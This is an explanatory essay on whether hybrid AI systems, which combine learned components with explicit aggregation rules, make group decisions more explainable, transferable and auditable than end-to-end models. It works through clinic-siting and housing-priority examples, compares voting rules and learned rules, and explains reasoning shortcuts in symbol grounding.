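# Explainability, transferability and auditability as arguments for hybrid structured AI in decisions about groups of people

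## The two kinds of system and the argument for structure

Hybrid structured AI builds decision systems from learned parts and explicit ones. The learned part is usually a neural network trained on data. The explicit part is something a person could write down, such as a formula, a legal rule or a voting procedure. The main alternative is an end-to-end system, a single trained network that takes in information about a case and returns the decision. Researchers have proposed both kinds for decisions about groups of people, such as which households get emergency aid first, or what joint statement a divided panel of citizens could sign. Advocates of hybrid systems claim three advantages: the people affected can get an explanation of a decision (explainability), builders can use the system or its parts for another population (transferability), and outsiders can check it against a stated standard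 (auditability).

### Definitions

A system is end-to-end if its designers fixed no meaning in advance for any step between input and decision. In a hybrid structured system, the designers fixed the meaning of some steps, and the parts pass each other values with stated meanings, such as "predicted benefit to this household, from 0 to 10". A component is a part with a name, a stated job, and an input and output that someone can read and replace. The trace is the record of the intermediate values and rules that led to one output.

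The term "end-to-end" can mislead because it also names a way of training, and a hybrid can be trained that way. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, describe systems such as DeepProbLog, which attach neural networks to a logic program and train the networks by sending the error signal back through the proof. The whole system is trained together, but its intermediate values still have stated meanings ("this image shows a 7"), so it is a hybrid. A language model that reads a prompt and answers with a choice is not. Singer, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Thrill-K Architecture*, made nearly the same distinction, between systems that keep all their knowledge in the network's trained parameters and systems that keep some of it in an outside store that people can read and update.

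Most of the literature on hybrids uses the term neurosymbolic AI. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) reserve that term for neural networks joined to symbolic components such as solvers or logical rules, and complain that others apply it to nearly any system said to reason. "Hybrid structured" is a little broader, since the explicit part of the system may be as simple as a sum.

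A decision about a group is one output that determines how several people fare. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) formalizes this by giving each of n participants a type θᵢ, which captures that person's preferences over outcomes, and using a social choice function h to map the whole profile (θ₁, …, θₙ) to one outcome. A bank that scores a thousand loan applicants separately makes a thousand individual decisions. An aid agency that divides a fixed budget among a thousand households makes one group decision, because money for one household is money another does not get. The agency has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and the procedure it uses to do so is the aggregation rule.

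### The main hybrid forms

The simplest hybrid passes a network's output to a rule. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a detector of misleading posts in which networks estimate the probability that someone has manipulated the image, that the image does not match the text, and that it comes from another context. A one-line logical rule then labels the post fake if any of the three holds. In a similar design, the concept bottleneck model, the network must first predict concepts that humans have named, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird in a photograph, and then use those concepts to predict its output, in this case the species.

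A common design for groups is to learn each person's preferences separately and then apply a stated rule to them. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) describes this design in systems that recommend films or places to several people at once. These systems run an ordinary recommender for each member, then merge the lists. The paper also describes other systems that learn the merging step from data, which places that step in the end-to-end category.

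The best-known example outside recommendation is probably the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes candidate statements, say 32, from the participants' written opinions. Another model predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per person, and the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting, picks the winner. An earlier system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), fed the predicted agreement scores directly into a formula for the group's welfare. *Habermolt* (2026) keeps the Schulze vote but gives each person an AI agent, and these agents write and rank the candidates.

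A language model can also write the objective that a solver optimises. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for public-health programmes that can reach only a limited number of people at each step. A health worker types a request such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". The language model writes candidate reward functions, short pieces of code that set how much each person's good health counts. An explicit selection step scores every candidate against each part of the request and picks one using a welfare formula the user chose. A planning algorithm then allocates the visits. In an earlier design, the language model also made the selection, and Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes picked functions that harmed one of the two groups while strongly favouring the other.

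Finally, every component can be a language model. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) splits institutional decisions such as insurance appeals into nine kinds of step, including retrieve, classify, verify and challenge. Each step has a fixed output format and a log entry. The formats and the order of the steps give such a pipeline its structure, but a neural network still carries out each step.

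### A clinic for three neighbourhoods

Suppose a council must choose one of three sites for a clinic that will serve three neighbourhoods. For each neighbourhood, a separate learned model uses records of travel times and illness to predict how much residents there would benefit from each site, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Site | Neighbourhood 1 | Neighbourhood 2 | Neighbourhood 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
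| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 3 | 15 |

The council has adopted the additive rule, which picks the option with the largest sum of individual scores. Here the rule picks site A, which maximises r₁(a) + r₂(a) + r₃(a), where rᵢ(a) is the predicted benefit of site a to neighbourhood i.

The trace consists of the nine predictions, the name of the rule and the three sums. It shows a resident of neighbourhood 3 that the system predicted site A would be nearly worthless to them, and why it chose A anyway. Compared with B, site A scores three points higher for each of neighbourhoods 1 and 2 and four points lower for neighbourhood 3, so its total is only two points higher. If the first model overrated site A by three points, B should have won. The result also depends on the rule, since one based only on the worst-off neighbourhood would have chosen B. The trace does not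 show why the third model predicted a 1.

An end-to-end system for the same task would take the same records and return "site A", or perhaps one score per site. It need not contain anything that corresponds to the benefit to neighbourhood 3. If it returned B instead, the council could not tell from the output whether the system had predicted different benefits or had predicted the same ones and given more weight to the worst-off area, which are very different points to disagree about.

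There is some evidence on how a language model would behave as the end-to-end system. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation without naming a rule. In the cases Du built so that two standard rules gave different answers, GPT-5.6 Sol committed to a single option 93.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 97.9%. The models differed in which rule their choices tended to match. Yet all three applied either rule without error when Du told them which one to use, and when the users said that the trade-off was theirs to make, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked.

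A language model would probably add a paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph is not a trace of how it decided. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) had four small open models pick ten items for groups of four people and explain how. Three of the models produced lists closest to those of the additive rule, but the explanations were less consistent. With 25 items to choose from, 76% of Llama 3.1's explanations cited an undefined popularity (items "well-liked by the group"), while 97% of Phi-4's described averaging the ratings. These models are much weaker than the ones Du tested, so the percentages are probably out of date. Both experiments also make end-to-end systems look better by giving the models the individual scores. A clinic system that worked directly from raw records would have no such scores to show.

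### The argument in its advocates' words

The case against end-to-end systems is a few years old. Singer and colleagues wanted new architectures because of these systems' "lack of flexibility, adaptability, explainability, reasoning and verification capabilities". Luc De Raedt, a leading researcher on combining logic with learning, gave a logician's version of the argument when he told Demers (2025), in *Interview with Luc De Raedt*, that "the proof is, in a sense, the explanation". He immediately added that the proof does not let him look deep inside the neural network.

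Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give perhaps the most careful statement of the argument in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. They write that hybrids are typically "interpretable by design", provided that the symbolic reasoning does not grow too complex and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. A user can then follow how particular symbols led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. Such an explanation is faithful to the explicit computation, but they too concede that it does not show how the network produced its symbols.

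Guo and colleagues make a much bolder claim about networks that feed a symbolic reasoner, writing that "any error can be traced definitively to a specific failure point", either a wrongly detected concept or a wrong rule. They argue that purely neural networks lack the discrete structure needed for this. But in their scorecard they rate these hybrid systems high on traceability and correction and low on verification, since nobody can prove that the network will detect the right concept. Kolli (2025) makes a blunter claim in *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains*, promising "reliable and auditable AI" for medicine and finance, and supports it largely with charts of synthetic data.

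A recurring idea about auditing is that the decision process itself should produce the record. Seck wants an audit trail "produced by the computation rather than derived from it". *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026) also builds auditability into the design, and locates a fault by trying a repair on each component to see which reduces the error most. Seck also claims that transferring the system to a new kind of decision "requires domain expertise, not engineering capacity", because the builders change configuration files and leave the engine unchanged.

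For decisions about groups, the argument for structure centres on the aggregation rule. Tessler and colleagues call the voting step of the Habermas Machine a "transparent lever" for controlling how much weight different perspectives get. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) uses textbook voting rules instead of newer learned methods, partly for their "transparent aggregation procedures". In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) presents a small model of how people think scarce aid should be allocated, with readable weights on seven ethical criteria. Nowak offers it as "an auditable reward substrate" for later allocation systems, but has so far trained it only on a synthetic population. Not everyone who wants structure agrees that more components make a system easier to check. Nowak opposes long pipelines because three models in a row would bring three sets of assumptions and leave "no single object you can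 audit".

### Seven premises

These statements bundle together several claims that could be true or false separately. Spelled out, the argument needs the following.

1. Outputs pass through named components. This looks true by definition, but it comes in degrees. AllotNet adds to its readable score a correction from a small neural network, so part of every score goes around the readable weights. In the Habermas Machine the voting rule can choose only among statements that a language model happened to write.

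2. The names are true of what the components carry. The number labelled "benefit to neighbourhood 3" has to be a prediction of that benefit, and not of, say, how often its residents visited a doctor last year. Marra and colleagues make this a condition of the whole argument, and the known ways for it to fail include reasoning shortcuts (a network gives a concept the wrong meaning and still gets the right answers) and leakage (the value carries extra information under its label).

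3. People can trace a wrong output to a faulty component. If site A proves a mistake, someone must be able to say whether a prediction was off or the council chose a bad rule. There are cases where this works. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns written laboratory instructions into a structured form and a fixed rule engine turns that form into robot commands. Essentially all the final errors came from the language model. But the engine there has a right answer for every input, and a rule for weighing neighbourhoods against each other does not.

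4. People can understand the trace. Nine numbers and a sum are easy. Thousands of households and seven criteria are not, and it is an empirical matter how far ordinary readers get. *HiBRIDGE* (2026), on robots that talk with groups, treats it as one: its designers expected explanations that follow the system's layers to be easier to understand than flat ones, and set up an online study to find out.

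5. Builders can reuse the parts elsewhere. Another town might keep the additive rule and retrain the three benefit models, or keep the models too. Marra and colleagues offer reusable components as a research hypothesis about unfamiliar cases. Seck reports that the same nine steps served in seven kinds of institutional decision, though Seck also built all seven.

6. Outsiders can check the parts. A journalist or court would need access to the three models and the rule, plus some standard to hold each of them to. A published log gives them less than that.

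7. End-to-end systems cannot offer the same by other means. Guo and colleagues assert something close to this, but their survey is poorly placed to support it. They admitted only papers that propose or evaluate a neurosymbolic design for some auditing purpose, 150 of them, so the survey did not look systematically at what auditors can do with ordinary networks.

Explainability, transferability and auditability all depend on the first two premises. If the value called "benefit to neighbourhood 3" actually represents something else, residents get a false explanation, the next town reuses a mislabelled part, and the auditor checks the wrong quantity.

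Beyond that, the three advantages depend on different premises. Explainability requires a trace that people can understand (4), and requires error localisation (3) only for explaining mistakes. Transferability requires reusable parts (5). A system can be transferable even if no layperson could follow its trace, provided the engineers can tell which part stopped working after the move (3). Auditability requires outsiders to have real access to the parts (6). An auditor can show that a system breaks a standard without knowing which component is to blame, but needs error localisation (3) to say what the council should fix.

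A council relies on premise 7 when it turns down a more accurate end-to-end system because the hybrid is easier to explain, transfer or audit, at least for whichever of the three it cares about. It doesn't need the premise if it only wants to publish reasons for its choice of site, since a hybrid with true labels and a readable trace would serve that purpose whatever other systems can do.

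## The aggregation rule as a named part

A system that serves several people needs an aggregation rule as well as predictions of what each person prefers, whereas a system that serves one person can often stop at the prediction. In the clinic example, the nine predictions do not determine where the clinic should go, and neither would more data on travel times or illness. If the designers don't write down a rule, the system will still weigh people against each other, but in a way that nobody chose.

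### One set of scores, several rules

With rᵢ(a) as the score of option a for person (or neighbourhood) i, the council's additive rule picks

a_add = argmaxₐ Σᵢ rᵢ(a).

The least-misery rule picks

a_lm = argmaxₐ minᵢ rᵢ(a).

The least-misery rule takes each site's lowest score from any neighbourhood and picks the site where that score is highest. The lowest scores are 1 for site A, 5 for B and 3 for C, so the rule picks B, whereas the additive rule picked A. Du concludes from this that if two established rules pick different options from the same ratings, the ratings alone cannot have determined the choice.

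Neither rule is obviously fairer. The additive rule would allow any loss to neighbourhood 3 if the other two gained even slightly more in total. The least-misery rule compares sites only by the score of their worst-off neighbourhood. If site A scored 10, 10 and 4, its sum would be 24 against B's 16, but the least-misery rule would still select B.

There are many other rules. The "most pleasure" rule picks the option with the single highest score, and approval voting counts each option's scores above a threshold. The Borda count uses only rankings. With three sites, each neighbourhood gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last, and tied sites split the points.

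| Rule | Site A | Site B | Site C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (sum) | 18 | 16 | 15 | A |
| Least misery (lowest score) | 1 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Most pleasure (highest score) | 9 | 6 | 8 | A |
| Approval (scores above 5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Approval (scores above 4) | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Borda count | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | A |

Approval voting switches from A to B when the threshold drops from 5 to 4, so the result can depend on a rule's parameters as well as on the choice of rule. The rules also make different assumptions about the scores. Adding scores makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of benefit in every neighbourhood, and comparing the lowest scores requires that a 5 in one neighbourhood is as good as a 5 in another. The Borda count needs neither assumption, but it cannot distinguish a site that is slightly worse for neighbourhood 3 from one that is useless to it.

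A rule can be written down without being part of the system. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) treats all such choices as one problem: find the decision d that maximises W(U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d)), where Uᵢ(d) is how well person i fares under d, and W is a formula for the group's welfare, such as the sum or the minimum. The paper describes two ways to combine this with machine learning. The first is to train a model only to predict accurately, then solve for the best d. For example, a bank might multiply an applicant's predicted chance of repaying by the size of the loan to get that applicant's utility, then divide its lending budget to maximise W. The second is to subtract λW from the error that training minimises, where λ sets how much welfare counts against accuracy, so that the network learns to output decisions directly.

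The designers chose W explicitly in both cases, but only the first system is a hybrid in the sense used here. A critic of the first system can replace the sum with the minimum and recompute the decision in seconds. To change the rule in the second, the designers would have to retrain the network, and no one could apply a different rule to its output because that output doesn't include predicted benefits.

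### Letting models vote

Virtual democracy is a proposal for making repeated decisions when it isn't possible to poll everyone affected each time. A food charity, for example, may have to make a hundred choices in a day, whereas a council chooses a clinic site once. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, describes three steps: collect examples of each person's judgements, learn a model of each person from them, and aggregate the models' predicted preferences with a voting rule whenever a decision comes up. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists applications to autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange. It also notes the limitation that these systems choose from a fixed set of options and, unlike the Habermas Machine, do not write new ones.

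The food-rescue system is probably the best documented. The Pittsburgh non-profit 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and caterers with recipient organisations. Its dispatchers made the matches by hand, each making more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent designing an alternative with 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

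Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "which of these two organisations should get the donation?" The questions described the organisations by features such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. From the answers, the researchers learned a list of weights βᵢ for each participant i, so that an organisation with features x has the predicted value βᵢ·x. To allow for some inconsistency in people's answers, they modelled the value a person feels on a given occasion as a random draw centred on βᵢ·x. They also tried neural networks, but the linear model predicted best and was the easiest to explain, so even the learned components of this system are readable.

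Participants could also write their own scoring rule by hand. Fifteen of them then compared their rule with the learned model and chose one to vote for them. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rule. One of the five, who directs a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers to new questions, against 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If he is right about himself, his rule represented his views better than the learned model did, despite predicting his answers less accurately.

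For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The participants set the weights, giving on average 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the voting power. A dispatcher makes the final choice after seeing the top twelve organisations, along with each one's Borda score, its average rank among each stakeholder group and the features on which it stands out.

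In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more evenly than the dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency, which the researchers measured by the distance the food travelled. They built the interface into software the charity already used, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, so these results don't show how the system performs in daily use.

On 50 new questions per person, the learned models of the voters matched between 56% and 94% of the answers. The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates such errors. Procaccia's version of the argument assumes that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true ranking, with a probability proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs on which the two rankings disagree and φ lies between 0 and 1. If the true Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, this noise is unlikely to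 reverse their order. It can still change close decisions, and the noise model leaves out shared bias, such as every voter's model giving too little weight to travel time.

Errors that look small person by person can therefore matter for the group. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) study platforms such as Polis, where thousands of people vote on each other's statements and nobody can read them all. Such platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes, and the researchers warn that these predictions can amplify, suppress or reorder the real patterns of support. They propose comparing the group-level patterns before and after prediction, as well as the usual check of how many individual votes the model got right. A clinic council would need a similar test, since three fairly accurate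 benefit models could still put the wrong site first.

### One formula for everyone

If every model votes, the trace is long. A charity might prefer to merge all the participants' weights into one list, publish it, and rank every donation by it. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes averaging the learned weights as a common approach in virtual democracy. For reasons of fairness, its own experiment instead learns one model per country and has the models vote. The data come from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

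*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging voters' weights can leave a large minority with no say in the ranking. Suppose 60% of voters want food to go to the areas with the most poverty, and 40% want exactly the reverse. The average is then the majority's weights scaled down. Scaling doesn't change a ranking, so the majority gets its way on every pair of organisations.

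Their standard of fairness, individual proportionality, requires that a group making up a share α of the voters agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of pairs, on average over many decisions. They prove that the angular mean always meets this standard. The angular mean minimises the squared angles to the voters' lists of weights, Σᵢ αᵢ∠(θ, θᵢ)², whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared distances. Here αᵢ is group i's share of the voters, θᵢ is its list of weights, and θ is the collective list.

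The proof assumes that the features of the options are spread evenly in all directions. Two lists separated by ω degrees then agree on a share 1 − ω/180 of pairs. In the example, the angular mean is 72° from the majority's list and 108° from the minority's, so it agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%.

The example also shows that a proportional rule can be hard to defend. Suppose the only features are poverty and the size of the organisation. A list 72° away from "poverty only" gives poverty a weight of about 0.31 and size a weight of about 0.95 (or −0.95). The charity could publish that rule in one line, but most of the weight would be on a feature that neither group cares about.

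The standard is also weaker than it sounds. A random ranking would agree with each voter on half of all pairs on average, so the result would match a 10% minority's preferences on less than 10% of pairs only if the rule systematically worked against that minority.

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on real preferences from the food-rescue study, the Moral Machine and a study of kidney exchange. They found that all five performed almost identically because the voters were so similar. In the food-rescue data, the least-favoured of 19 voters agreed with each rule on roughly 58% of the pairs, which is not much better than a coin flip.

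The rules' results diverged when the researchers kept only the two features on which voters disagreed most. In the kidney data, the least-favoured voter got 0.3 times the proportional share under the ordinary average, 3.3 times under the angular mean and 11 times under the Borda count. Proportional Sequential Borda did best, at 76 times. It fills the ranking from the top and cuts a voter's weight each time it places an option that the voter ranked highly. In the most divided samples, the plain Borda count did about as badly as the ordinary average.

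Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed list of weights, however the weights are averaged, can guarantee proportionality within every batch of options, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. Proportional Sequential Borda can guarantee it, up to rounding, because it adjusts to each batch. It is still a stated procedure that anyone can rerun, but the charity would no longer have a single list of weights to publish.

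### A language model with no stated rule

The obvious alternative is to give a language model everyone's preferences and ask it for a decision. Waterschoot and colleagues tested small models on this task, using 1,500 random groups of four with 25, 50 or 75 items to choose from. They compared each model's list with those that four known rules would produce, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. With 25 items, the lists from Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Phi-4 scored about 0.9 against the additive rule. Gemma 3 came closest to the most-pleasure rule, at 0.95. These scores slightly overstate how well the models did, since a random list scored 0.67. With 75 items, the match with the additive rule fell to between 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.41 for random lists.

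The explanations also changed with the number of items, but these changes did not match those in the lists. Llama's explanations mentioned averaging in 21% of cases with 25 items and 74% with 75, while its lists moved further from the one averaging would produce. Because all four people had rated every item, averaging and adding give the same list, so a model that averaged without error would have scored 1. Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity in 11% of the smallest cases and 64% of the largest, although the items were only numbered labels with ratings.

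Du's experiment used current models and much smaller problems (two users, five options). Half of the 2,000 cases used random ratings and half used real film ratings. Three models answered each case under three instructions, for a total of 18,000 responses. In the instructions, the users left authority over the rule open, kept it for themselves, or delegated it to the model. The table covers the cases in which the additive and least-misery rules disagreed.

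| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to one option, authority left open | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Committed, users kept authority | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Committed, users delegated authority | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated: additive choice, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Delegated: additive choice, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

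The models followed a clear statement about who decides. When both users had the same favourite, the models mostly recommended it even when instructed to leave trade-offs to the users. This suggests that they were responding to whether the users' preferences conflicted, and not just to a cue to hold back.

The models had no stable rule of their own. In one case, the first user rated the five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second rated them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. When left to decide freely, GPT and Qwen picked the third option, which has the largest sum, and Claude picked the fourth, which gives each user a 4. With authority left open, GPT's choices matched the additive rule 95.5% of the time on random ratings but only 55.6% on film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude, so a council using such a system to choose a clinic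 could get a different answer by asking again.

When Du named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so inability does not explain any of this. That result supports stating a rule, but it counts against the need for a separate component, since one sentence in the prompt was enough. The test was easy, however, with two users and five options, and Du cites earlier work in which language models' accuracy depended on the complexity of the group and on how the prompt laid out the preferences. Ordinary code can add up the scores of a thousand households without its accuracy depending on either. But once the council has announced the rule and the scores, anyone can redo the sum, whether code or a language model produced the answer.

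### Naming a rule and justifying it

A council that publishes "we add up the scores" has told neighbourhood 3 how it lost, but has not given it a reason to accept the result. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make this point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, where they argue that a system cannot avoid moral theory by aggregating what people want. Someone still has to decide who counts, how to represent their views and which procedure combines them. On their account, aggregation only moves the moral choice, often to where it is hard to see.

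In the food-rescue system, the people who eat the food had no vote. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for these recipients and the researchers judged that the recipients knew too little about how donations travel. The charity's staff received nearly half the voting power. Of the 15 participants who were asked, 13 put the charity's staff highest, but a different group might not have. The researchers proposed the Borda count and then discussed it with five participants at a workshop. None of these choices follows from the participants' preferences about food, though each may be reasonable.

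Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of desirable conditions, so choosing a method means choosing at least one condition to give up. Baum and Slavkovik also draw on Amartya Sen's argument that some matters belong to the individual, which means they should not be decided by aggregation.

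The choice of rule sometimes doesn't affect the decision. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) prove that many well-known voting rules pick the same option if majority comparisons never form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). A designer could then cite the good properties of all those rules as reasons for the decision. But these rules use only rankings, so the result does not apply to the dispute between the sum and the minimum in the clinic case, which is about the size of gains and losses. The approach also begins by summarising all the voters in one model, and Baharav and colleagues' example shows that a minority can lose its influence when voters are averaged into one model.

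Baum and Slavkovik's own answer is better. They do not reject aggregation, but think that where people disagree about moral principles, the best available procedure is one that makes its assumptions explicit, allows scrutiny and stays open to revision. A named rule makes its assumptions explicit and is much easier to scrutinise. Residents of neighbourhood 3 can work out that the least-misery rule would have chosen site B, and can argue for it at the next meeting, provided they understand the rule. Revision still depends on whether the council will listen, and winning the argument in one town would not show that the same rule suits another.

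So the relocation objection is correct, but it does not favour end-to-end systems, because they also relocate the choice, to a less visible place. When language models are trained on people's pairwise preferences, the formula for the training error combines those preferences. *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026; this is Wan Du, not the Du of the experiment above) points out that the usual training method works much like a Borda count, even when the designers meant to take no position on how to combine the preferences.

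### Rules that networks learn

An and Du's review describes networks that learn the aggregation rule too, which challenges the argument for structure more directly. Researchers train these networks on many example elections, often with designs that ignore the order of the voters and so treat all voters alike. Some networks imitate voting rules that are very slow to compute exactly. Others learn whatever rule produces the most total welfare or the best outcome for the worst-off. A clinic system could use such a network in place of the additive rule. It would still have a component called "aggregation" that takes nine readable scores and outputs a site, but nobody could read the rule.

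The review reports experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which networks trained to imitate a voting rule predicted its winners accurately but often broke the principles that define it, especially on elections unlike those in training. One likely reason is that these principles matter mostly in rare cases. For example, monotonicity requires that moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts that option. The Borda count satisfies this principle by construction, but a network that agrees with the Borda count on nearly every test election can still violate it on the rest. If a resident's support for a site made it lose, the resident would have good reason to complain.

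Supporters of learned rules can reasonably answer that classical rules break desirable principles too. According to work that An and Du review, some classical rules do so often on realistic preferences, and training can make a network break the principles less often. Researchers have also trained networks directly on the principles, or reduced a specific fault in a network that imitates a known rule, such as elections in which a voter would have done better by staying at home. A learned rule might therefore treat the three neighbourhoods better, over many decisions, than any rule the council could write down.

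The council would find it hard to promise anything about a particular decision. An and Du list certifying that a trained rule satisfies a given principle, beyond testing it on samples, as an open problem. The council can prove to neighbourhood 3 that ranking site B higher will never count against B under the Borda count, but for most learned rules it can only report that this has not happened in the tests so far.

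## Whether a component's name describes what it carries

The council's sums would still be correct, and its trace would look the same, if the nine values called "benefit" measured something else. In a hybrid system the designers choose the names, but a trained network usually supplies the values, so someone has to make sure that each value measures what its name describes. This problem, which researchers call symbol grounding, is the main reason to think that a system built from named parts can still be opaque.

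### Right decisions from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified driving task to explain the problem. A network looks at dashcam images and reports whether each one contains a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. A fixed rule then makes the car stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Labelling every light and pedestrian by hand is expensive, so developers usually train such systems on images labelled only with the final answer, "stop" or "go".

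A network that reports "red light" whenever it detects either a red light or a pedestrian gets every one of these answers right, and so does a network that swaps the two labels. Both have learned reasoning shortcuts. Training rewards only correct final answers, so it does not favor the intended meanings.

Marconato and colleagues point out that this is harmless if people only want correct decisions under the original rule. The car stops when it should, but its explanation is already false, since it may report that it stopped for a red light on a street that has none. The decisions go wrong when someone reuses the concepts. If the same network is put in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

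### Twenty-seven assignments

The same thing can happen in decisions about people. Suppose a housing office gives priority to anyone who is disabled or homeless. A network takes each applicant's file as input and outputs two values, "disabled" and "homeless", and a rule grants priority if either is true. The office trains the network on old files and the decisions that followed, with no separate record of why each person got priority. The files include people in all four situations (neither, disabled only, homeless only, both), and the network can learn any way of assigning the two values to files.

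To count how many ways of assigning meanings to the two values would give perfect decisions, we can write each situation as a pair (d, h), where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The rule refuses priority to (0, 0) and grants it to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

- The network must report people in situation (0, 0) as (0, 0), because every other report would give them priority. That is 1 option.
- It can report people in situation (1, 0) as any of the three pairs that give priority. The same goes for (0, 1) and for (1, 1). That is 3 × 3 × 3 options.

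The total is 1¹ × 3³ = 27. One of these assignments is intended, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, M situations leading to the same decision multiply the count by Mᴹ, a pattern Marconato and colleagues take from earlier work. With a third qualifying condition, seven situations would lead to priority, and the count would be 7⁷ = 823,543. These figures cover only deterministic assignments, in which everyone in the same situation gets the same report. A network can also learn mixtures of them.

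Now the office opens a new programme for disabled people only. It keeps the trained network and changes the rule to "priority if disabled". The table shows what happens under four of the 27 assignments.

| Report for disabled only | Report for homeless only | Report for both | Who gets into the new programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| disabled | homeless | both | Disabled people, as intended |
| homeless | disabled | both | Homeless people who are not disabled, and people who are both |
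| disabled | disabled | disabled | Everyone who is disabled or homeless |
| homeless | homeless | homeless | Nobody |

Only 4 of the 27 assignments work for the new programme. The network must report people who are only homeless as homeless only (1 way), and it may report each of the two groups of disabled people as either "disabled" or "both" (2 × 2 ways). All 27 had a perfect record under the old rule, on new files as well as on the training files, so the office could not foresee the failures from that record.

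The count shows only what training permits. Training does not pick assignments at random and may well favour the intended one, so the office's chance of success is not necessarily 4 in 27. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, although researchers have found them in many benchmarks. More data of the same sort would not reduce the count, because it is already calculated for unlimited data. Switching to another hybrid design would not reduce it either, since all designs that apply the rule exactly have the same deterministic shortcuts.

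Rules for groups seem especially open to this problem. Most of them treat people equally, so the result stays the same if two people's scores are swapped. Suppose the clinic council had trained a single network only on its past choices of site. The network could have swapped the benefits to neighbourhoods 1 and 3 without changing any sum or any lowest score. Residents of neighbourhood 3 would read that site A is worth 9 points to them when it is worth 1. Giving each neighbourhood its own model and its own records, as the council did, prevents this swap. But one model could still add a point to every site while another subtracts a point, because the sums would stay the same.

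### What changes the count

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the rule, the training data, the training objective, and the range of functions the network can learn. Most remedies change one of these. The housing example is small enough that we can count the effect of each change.

| Change to the training | Assignments with perfect outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| The data contain nobody who is both disabled and homeless | 36 |
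| The network must give each of the four situations a different report | 6 |
| The network also learns from decisions of the disabled-only programme | 4 |
| The old decisions record which kind of help each person got | 1 |
| Separate networks read separate medical and housing records | 1 |
| The office labels both concepts for people with exactly one condition | 3 |
| The office labels both concepts for people in all four situations | 1 |

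The count rises to 36 when one group is missing because nothing restricts the network's output for that group. It falls to 1 when the old decisions distinguish disability help, housing help and both, because each situation has its own outcome. Using these more detailed decisions is probably the easiest remedy if the office kept records of them. If it didn't, it can't rewrite the eligibility rule just to make training easier.

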